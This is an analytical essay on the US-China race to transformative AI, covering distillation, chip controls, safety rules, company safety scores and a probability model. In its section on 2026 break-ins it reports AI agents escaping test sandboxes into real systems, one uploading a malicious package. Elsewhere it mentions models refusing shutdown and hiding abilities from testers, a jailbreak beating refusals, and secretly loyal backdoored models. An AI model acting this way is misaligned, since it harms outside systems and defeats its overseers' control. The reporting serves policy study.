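In January 2025 DeepSeek published a useful test of how much distillation can transfer, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It took a mid-sized model from Alibaba and trained one version by trial and error and another on 800,000 examples drawn mainly from R1. These were the results on a mathematics competition and on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that CAISI also uses:

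| | Trial and error | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47% | 73% | 80% |
| Science | 55% | 62% | 72% |

Distillation closed nearly four fifths of the gap to R1 in mathematics and less than half of it in science. DeepSeek could read all of its own model's reasoning, whereas American companies hide much of their models' reasoning.

American companies say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as The Next Web reports, and OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But at a thousand tokens (word fragments) each, 16 million exchanges would come to only about a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained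 Kimi K2. That is too little to have replaced the main training run, but it could have improved the last stage of training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools.

The White House took the companies' side on 23 April 2026 in memorandum NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (AP, 2026). He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to look for ways to punish those responsible. He conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capability (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). A House committee had advanced a bill the day before to list offenders publicly and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

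In September three US agencies went further and named six Chinese companies. In a joint cybersecurity advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), they call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and say it makes their development times "significantly shorter", though the advisory's summary gives no figure in months. They also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation.

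China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry instead told reporters that distillation is a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the false accounts and broken terms of use. American companies can see suspicious traffic on their own systems, so their evidence that someone collected the answers is fairly strong. But they cannot see what a Chinese company did with those answers, and nobody has published a measurement of how far behind Chinese models would be without them.

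A company can close suspicious accounts, but a distiller may look much like a large customer. The surest defence is to keep the model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but that means giving up sales. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, recommends that policy also address the link between distillation and chips, since a distiller needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

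### Models that anyone can download

A state can download open-weight models, so it doesn't need to steal them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, so a state that relies on downloaded models may be further behind than the four-month figure suggests.

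Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. China therefore gains little from American open models. Countries with no leading developers of their own have the most to gain from Chinese ones, and American controls on model exports would not change that.

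American businesses use the Chinese models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk in a report and named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The second recommendation conflicts with a policy of keeping models from rivals, because every other government, including those Washington most wants to hold back, could download any better open models that American companies released.

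### What copying offers isolated and unstable states

An isolated state could run a good copy of a model on little hardware. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 takes up about half a terabyte when each parameter is stored in four bits. It fits on a single server with eight H200s, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. If North Korea or Iran smuggled in a few dozen of these servers, it would have enough to help its hackers, weapons engineers and censors.

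A state that relied on open models would be months behind, because companies release them after the closed models they are catching up with. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has the same limit, since nobody can collect those outputs until the other model is on sale. To reach transformative AI first, the state would have to improve on what it copied faster than the leader improved on the original, and that takes a great many chips.

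A state that steals weights can get a model that the leader has not released. Suppose it steals them just as the leader's model becomes able to do AI research by itself. At first the two states have equally good models. But if the thief has 1% as many chips, it can run only 1% as many automated researchers, and the leader will regain its lead within weeks.

The exception is a leader that stops to test its model. If it pauses for three months, a thief that skips the tests can use those months to catch up or go ahead, even with fewer chips. China is the only follower with enough chips to gain much from such a pause. A leader that wants to use its lead for safety therefore has to keep its weights secret for as long as the tests last, and if it suspects a theft, it may decide that testing is too risky.

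A state that steals a model can cause an accident even if it never takes the lead, because it would be running a model that its makers had not finished testing, perhaps without the monitoring they had built around it. If the state is also unstable, the model's weights could pass to a faction or a buyer. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold them to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan needed about a decade to turn the designs into material for a bomb, whereas a buyer who already had the chips could use stolen model weights the same week.

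### How much does denial lengthen the lead?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much ending chip smuggling and rental would add to the lead over China, but the estimates already given allow a rough one. If smuggled and rented chips make up half of China's AI compute, closing both routes would halve it. The compute in leading training runs grows about 4.2-fold a year, so losing half would set China back by ln 2 ÷ ln 4.2 years, or just under six months. But Chinese companies have lagged by only seven months on average, when the same calculation gave a lag of between one and two and a half years. If the setback from closing both routes is shorter by the same proportion, it would add between one and a half and three and a half months to the lead.

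The true effect could be smaller. Companies short of chips can keep their best ones for training and serve customers with the rest, and SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The effect could also be much larger once AI does most AI research, because a country with half the chips would then have half as many AIs doing research. For a country with a seven-month lead, even two more months would be useful if it used them to test its models.

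Licensed sales have made little difference so far. Epoch AI estimates that China had legally imported or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The 40,000 licensed H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s, add about 3% to that total. Megaspeed alone bought more than three times as many chips as were sold under license.

Defenders of the H200 sales hoped the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the chips help Chinese companies in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's push to replace them. Chinese companies bought few H200s even though they were renting and allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips in large numbers. This is probably because Beijing does not want them to depend on licences that Washington can withdraw, rather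 than because they prefer Chinese chips. Chinese regulators had already discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025.

Critics argue that the controls have backfired. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese chip production grew faster as the controls tightened, and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find the efficient methods they then published. The timing fits, but China had set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, so the growth may not be a response to them. If selling chips did not slow China's programme in 2026, withholding them may not speed it up much. Controls on chipmaking tools also limit how much Chinese factories can produce, however well funded and motivated they are. The argument about efficiency is stronger, because China would keep the better methods even if it later obtained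 plenty of chips.

The controls also affect how the two governments see each other. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the distillation claims in September and over the remote-access rule in November, according to EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Tang. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If controls lengthen the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.6.

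Protecting model weights is much less provocative than withholding chips, because it doesn't deny China anything it could otherwise have bought. It also keeps rivals from catching up by theft during the months when a careful leader would be testing its model. The US government has nevertheless put most of its effort into chips.

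## Which state would be less careful?

Outsiders can see how careful governments and companies are now, though nobody can observe how a government will behave in the last months before transformative AI. They can look at the rules in force, tests before release, published safety plans, spending on safety research, the handling of accidents, and whether anyone can stop a project. The leading American companies do better than their Chinese rivals on most of these, while China has more binding national rules. This comparison does not cover how either state would use an AI that obeyed it.

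### Rules, and the power to stop a project

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. By March 2025 they had registered 346 services. A laboratory that uses a model only internally does not have to register it. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should not answer. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", and most of them concern a model's output rather than its capabilities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label text, images and sound made by AI.

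Newer Chinese documents deal more directly with control. Under guidelines that the internet regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That autumn the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on liability. A provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026).

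China also has a national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee called TC260 writes under the regulator's guidance. The 2024 edition already recognised that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The government launched the third edition on 14 September 2026 (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) treats self-improving AI as a trend already under way and describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test into real systems. It also ranks promoting innovation first among its aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous edition was not binding, though it might foreshadow standards and regulations.

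The United States has no national law that requires safety tests before a model is released. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also give the state government summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Chinese registration does not cover internal use. But the maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, and most of the incidents developers must report involve death or injury. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are at risk because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

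US federal policy relies on companies' consent. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine their models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Later that month Trump cancelled the signing of an order on early government access to models because, Newsday reports, he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Models of racing predict this kind of cut in safety checks, although fear of losing the lead was not the only reason for it, since the companies had also lobbied against heavier oversight.

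The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
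- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". An auditor who found a serious danger could tell the board, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government any power to stop the project.

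Washington has that power anyway. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security under export-control law. Beijing can act at least as abruptly. In November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing is willing to slow down model releases. But neither government has yet shown that it would stop a project for fear of losing control of the AI, and either could also order a company to move faster.

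### What companies do

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Testing for risks | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
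| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.8 and the three Chinese ones 0.7. The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. Chinese rules also focus on these harms, which suggests that regulation has had some effect. The American companies also differ widely from one another. If xAI reached transformative AI first, the United States would have won the race through a company with a lower safety score than Zhipu or Alibaba.

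The index probably exaggerates the national gap somewhat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint in AI, gives companies credit for answering its survey and endorsing its statement on superintelligence. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The index also gives credit for commitments made through the G7 and the European Union, which matter less to a company in Beijing. But none of this explains the failing grades for risk testing, or why the three Chinese companies had not published safety frameworks. Zhipu had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish one.

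Tests of the models themselves point the same way. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. On 9 December 2026, Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reported that Moonshot's newest model had refused none of the institute's hacking tasks. Anyone can download that model, so Moonshot cannot add refusals to the copies already in use.

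These tests measure protection against misuse. There is less evidence on loss of control, and companies in both countries do poorly on it. The index's highest grade for planning against existential danger was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, while all three Chinese companies failed. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors while safety against loss of control stagnated. The Chinese think tank that tested the coding models accepted that AGI could escape control, but gave the danger medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

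Chinese safety practice is changing quickly. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, in the autumn of 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyber attacks. Chinese researchers were already publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before May 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Chinese and American companies don't publish figures for safety spending that outsiders can compare, and promises are a poor substitute for such figures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it then had to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

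Leading American AI companies have also backed away from the promises that would have slowed them most in a race. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and it is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

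### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July OpenAI agents escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

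Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

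The known Chinese case is milder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment built by the British AI Security Institute but did not attack anyone, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Frontier Security, an American firm, reported the escape and blamed the model's weak safeguards. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) notes a dispute over whether the test environment's configuration was to blame.

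Two factors other than recklessness account for much of the difference between American and Chinese companies. First, a model can break into a company only if it is good at hacking, and American models are better at it. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on British and American tests of that skill, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Second, American companies run far more AI. They have about five times China's share of the compute in known large clusters, so they would have about five times as many accidents if accidents were equally likely for each hour of compute.

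The other possible explanation is that Chinese developers disclose less. Anthropic published its own cases, while an outsider revealed Moonshot's. Chinese authorities have hidden evidence of accidents before. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, workers buried part of the wreckage at the site within a day or so. After a public outcry, the government slowed its trains and suspended approvals of new lines. The lack of reported break-ins by Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that their developers are careful.

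Neither explanation excuses what the American companies did. More capable models need safer tests, and Anthropic's models reached real systems through the company's own test setup. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Australia did not hear about the Medicare incident for about three months. The leader was not careful enough by any reasonable standard, even if the follower was no better.

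The coming months should help show why Chinese companies have reported no break-ins. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5, so a lack of skill in Chinese models no longer explains much. If Chinese companies now test such models on a large scale and still report no break-ins, they either contain them better or are less willing to admit failures. Outside tests of how they isolate their models could show which explanation is right.

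### Intentions

The usual argument against a Chinese lead is that the Communist Party would use AI to make its rule permanent. East Germany's secret police needed about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people, and still could not read everything those people wrote, as AI could. A loyal automated army could also protect a ruler from his own side, which has historically been the main threat. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who were forced out between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32.

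Evidence suggests that the Party means to keep AI politically obedient. China already tests whether a chatbot respects official values as part of registration, and the China Media Project (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". President Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In a one-party state, that can mean control by the Party as well as preventing AI from escaping human control. The wish to keep AI obedient may also make China more careful about alignment.

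But China does not need to be first to do this. A government could watch its own citizens with AI that is a year old. Coming first would matter if it gave China a decisive strategic advantage and China then chose to impose its will abroad.

A race won by a democracy could also end badly, because a small group within it could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. Insiders at a developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it later helps to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable system to themselves for long enough to out-plan everyone else.

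Companies can resist a democratic government, at least for now. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A Chinese company seems very unlikely to refuse the People's Liberation Army so publicly. But the Pentagon still had access to AI after the refusal. According to the White House, it announced agreements in May 2026 to put eight leading companies' systems on classified networks. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the company's system had been used.

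The Chinese Communist Party already controls the country's courts, press and army, so AI would mainly help it keep power. An American group trying to seize power would first have to overcome elections, courts and rival companies. On present evidence, lasting repression is therefore more likely in China, though a secret government programme that took over the leading American AI companies would remove rival companies as an obstacle.

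Public opinion abroad is mixed on the United States and China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. The *Democracy Perception Index* (Alliance of Democracies, 2025), a larger survey of general attitudes to these powers, found that more people viewed the United States negatively than positively, while the reverse was true of China. Many governments would prefer that neither country win the AI race by a wide margin.

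### Instability

Political instability could change who controls either country's AI. Xi is 73 and has no designated successor. In January 2026 he had China's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, placed under investigation, after several years of purges in the armed forces. The purges may protect him from a coup or be a sign that he fears one. If the succession were contested while a Chinese laboratory was close to transformative AI, it would be unclear whose orders the laboratory should follow.

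Power in the United States changes hands on a fixed timetable, which makes a violent struggle less likely but policy less steady. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 showed that even scheduled transfers of power can be threatened. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's *Modernization* (1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. That finding is reassuring about the United States, but it is based on a period when anyone seizing power needed the cooperation of many people.

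Control of a company can change faster than control of a country. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. If OpenAI had had a transformative system that week, nobody outside the company could have said who controlled it. Because China's open-weight models are available to everyone, plotters in a coup could not gain exclusive control of them, but no government could recall them either.

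### Would the comparison hold?

The United States and China each see danger in the other's AI. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, calls Chinese advanced AI "a serious and growing threat" to American national security. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Both concerns have some basis, since Chinese developers give away models with weak safeguards and American companies have built the most capable hacking tools. But each government judges care by the standard it meets best, Washington by companies' tests and disclosures and Beijing by state control. At their September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), though the two agreed to set up a channel on AI safety.

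The low Chinese grades may reflect China's current position in the race rather than a lasting difference. In Armstrong's model, a follower that minds losing takes less care than the leader, and the index scores fit this pattern across countries. The three highest scores went to companies near the front, and the lowest went to Mistral, which is well over a year behind and works in the region with the strictest AI law. Leading companies are also richer and can afford larger safety teams, which could also explain the pattern. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that Chinese companies would be as careless if they led, or American ones as careful if they trailed.

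Outsiders can't yet grade the habits that would matter in the last months of a race. A company might use its best model only internally, to speed up research, and without a release it wouldn't have to register the model or submit it to outside testing. If a government took charge, it might classify the results, and published safety frameworks, where American companies have their clearest advantage, would then reveal very little. What companies have given up to be careful is better evidence than the commitments they have signed. Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and Zhipu accepted some delay by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. But neither company believed then that a few weeks would decide who ruled the world.

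## What is the overall chance that a less careful state is first?

We can estimate the overall chance by multiplying each state's chance of arriving first by the chance that it would be less careful than whoever would otherwise have won, then adding up the results.

Suppose only the United States and China are in the race. Let *p* be the chance that China is first, and *q* the chance that China is the less careful of the two. If one of them must be less careful, and carelessness does not affect speed, the chance that the less careful state is first is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The second term is the chance that the United States is both first and less careful.

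"China is first" and "a less careful state is first" are therefore the same event only if *q* is 1. If *q* is 0.5, because nobody can tell which country would be more careful, the chance that a less careful state is first is 50%, however likely China is to be first. An ill-meaning state being first is a separate event. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some people fear the United States could also take an authoritarian path.

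### How likely is China to be first?

Suppose we expect China to reach transformative AI *L* months after the United States. Let *S* be the standard deviation of this gap, which measures how far the actual gap might stray from *L*. If the gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability that China is first is Φ(−*L*/*S*), the share of the curve more than *L*/*S* standard deviations below the mean.

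Epoch AI's average gap of seven months is a reasonable starting value for *L*. With that gap, China's chance of being first is 28% if *S* is 12 and 12% if *S* is 6. If *S* stays at 12, the chance is 40% when *L* is 3 and 18% when *L* is 11, the number of months scaling01 forecast China would take to match Mythos Preview.

The value of *S* is a judgement. The measured gap has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.5 months and would give China less than a 1% chance of being first. But those three years were uneventful compared with what might happen before transformative AI. Forecasters allow for more variation. In April 2026 the group Sentinel expected an open-source model to match Mythos around 15 December, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A bell curve that wide has a standard deviation of about seven months, even though the forecast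 concerned matching a model that already existed.

Several events could raise *S*:

- A new method might need far fewer chips. Its inventor might not keep the advantage for long, though. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which explains the forecasts behind the group's *AI 2027* scenario, argues that ideas leak through published papers, hiring and spying.
- A war over Taiwan could cut the United States off from the factories that make its best chips. It would still have most of the chips already in use, so China would gain mainly if the war came years before transformative AI.
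- Theft of model weights could close the gap overnight.
- Nationalisation would let a government pool its companies' chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's advanced chips and puts two thirds of them into one project. That project has 10% of the world total, against 15 to 20% for the leading American one, so a fivefold national advantage shrinks to twofold or less. If Washington pooled the same fraction of its own chips, the advantage would be fivefold again.
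- The leader might pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. A delay that both countries observed might leave their order unchanged, but one that only the leader observed would help the follower.

A bell curve is a poor model of rare, large events like these. Suppose that *L* is 7 and *S* is 6, but there is a 10% chance that the United States pauses alone for a year. If it did pause, China would arrive five months before the United States on average, and its chance of being first would be 80%. Including the possibility of a pause raises China's overall chance of being first from 12% to 19%.

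The curve may also overstate China's chances, because it doesn't distinguish between catching up and overtaking, even though copying helps much more with catching up.

### What have forecasters said?

The best-known estimate comes from Justin Lin, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. At a Chinese industry meeting in January 2026, he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent," and he thought even 20% was very optimistic, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* reports his reason, which was that American computing resources were ten to a hundred times larger.

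With *L* = 7, a 20% chance corresponds to an *S* of about eight months. But it is unclear what Lin was estimating. Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026) describes the 20% as the chance of leapfrogging the leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs", which would leave out a Chinese lead gained by theft or an American pause. Lin also gave the estimate six months before Kimi K3 came out.

By November 2025, 61 people had answered a related question on Metaculus, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). They gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. The remaining 26% covered every other developer, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies, so these forecasters put China's chance below 26%, and probably well below.

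In May 2026, Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8%. The market covers only a few months and depends on which model ranks first in Arena's user votes. A Chinese company could rank first and still be far from transformative AI.

A small play-money market, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, comes closer to the definition of transformative AI. It is about which state or supranational body will first grow at an annualised rate of more than 30%. In November 2025 the United States was at 38%, China at 22% and Singapore at 6%. The market is an imperfect guide to who will build transformative AI first, because a small, rich country such as Singapore could grow very fast by using AI built elsewhere.

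Other forecasters have not given a number. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never quite catches up, but a scenario doesn't give the probability of the events it describes. Recorded Future (2025) judged China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by its target date of 2030, though it thought Chinese models might lead at times or in some fields. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will top a major leaderboard, but gives no odds.

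Together, these estimates suggest that China has about a 10% to 25% chance of reaching transformative AI first if it arrives within five years, although *L* = 7 and *S* = 12 gives 28%. None of the estimates deserves much confidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, and that their answers change substantially with the wording of the question.

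### Does an early date favour the United States?

The state with the most compute now is more likely to be first if transformative AI arrives early, because a follower would have less time to build its own chip industry. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. The group expects the American lead to fall almost to zero by 2030 under poor enforcement, and to last until 2035 or beyond under strict enforcement. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s.

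A large supply of talented researchers would not make up for missing chips before then, according to the same analysis. In its model, AI that increases the number of top-level researchers a thousandfold makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. Having two to four times as much human talent as the United States would therefore make little difference for China.

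A later date also leaves more time for surprises. Suppose that each year's surprises are independent of the last and shift the gap with a standard deviation of six months. After *T* years, *S* is then 6√*T* months. These are China's chances of being first for three values of *L*:

| Years until transformative AI | *S* in months | *L* = 3 | *L* = 7 | *L* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 31% | 12% | 1% |
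| 4 | 12 | 40% | 28% | 12% |
| 9 | 18 | 43% | 35% | 22% |

China's chance rises with time in every column, even though the expected lead stays the same. If the lead also shrinks, the relevant cell is further down and to the left in the table. If the lead grows, as the American think tank CNAS (2025) expected, that could cancel the effect of the extra time. CNAS argued that an advantage in compute reinforces itself, because compute helps a country find more efficient methods as well as train larger models.

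The four-year row matches the median Metaculus forecast from July 2026, which put the first general AI in November 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a much later median date from its expert panel, 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. Its definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. By 2050 *S* would be about 29 months, and a seven-month lead would leave China with a 40% chance of being first. A forecast made now is very weak evidence of which country will be ahead then.

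### From China's chance to the total

China is more likely than the United States to be the less careful state, because its companies test less for dangerous capabilities and have weaker safety plans. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also expects a Chinese leader to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover, since far fewer people in China have studied the danger closely. But American companies have weakened their promises to pause, and their models have broken into real systems. A fair range for *q* is 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.7 in the middle.

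These are the results with *p* at 28%, rounded to whole numbers. The last column drops the assumption that carelessness has no effect on speed and has the less careful country arrive three months sooner than it otherwise would.

| *q* | China first and less careful | US first and less careful | Total | Total if carelessness saves three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 36% | 50% | 58% |
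| 0.7 | 20% | 22% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 7% | 32% | 41% |

The total falls as *q* rises because the United States is more likely to be first. Greater confidence that it is also the more careful country therefore lowers the chance that the winner will be the less careful one.

The last column is probably more accurate, since a state that skips tests gains time. When *q* is 0.7, China has a 37% chance of being first if it is the less careful country and a 20% chance if the United States is. If either country came first, that would therefore be evidence that it was the less careful one.

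These totals don't measure how large the difference in care would be. The two countries might take nearly the same precautions, especially if they keep to shared rules. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs. If there is a 30% chance of no real difference, a 50% chance that China is less careful and a 20% chance that the United States is, the total falls from 41% to 28%, before accounting for the time that carelessness saves.

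### Other states, and unstable ones

There is no good estimate of the chance that a country other than the United States or China will be first. JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race", and the distribution of chips supports that. But officials told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that Japanese as well as Chinese models had come closer than intelligence agencies expected. If other states had a combined 3% chance of being first, and were all less careful than both the United States and China, the overall chance that a less careful state is first would rise only from 41% to 43%.

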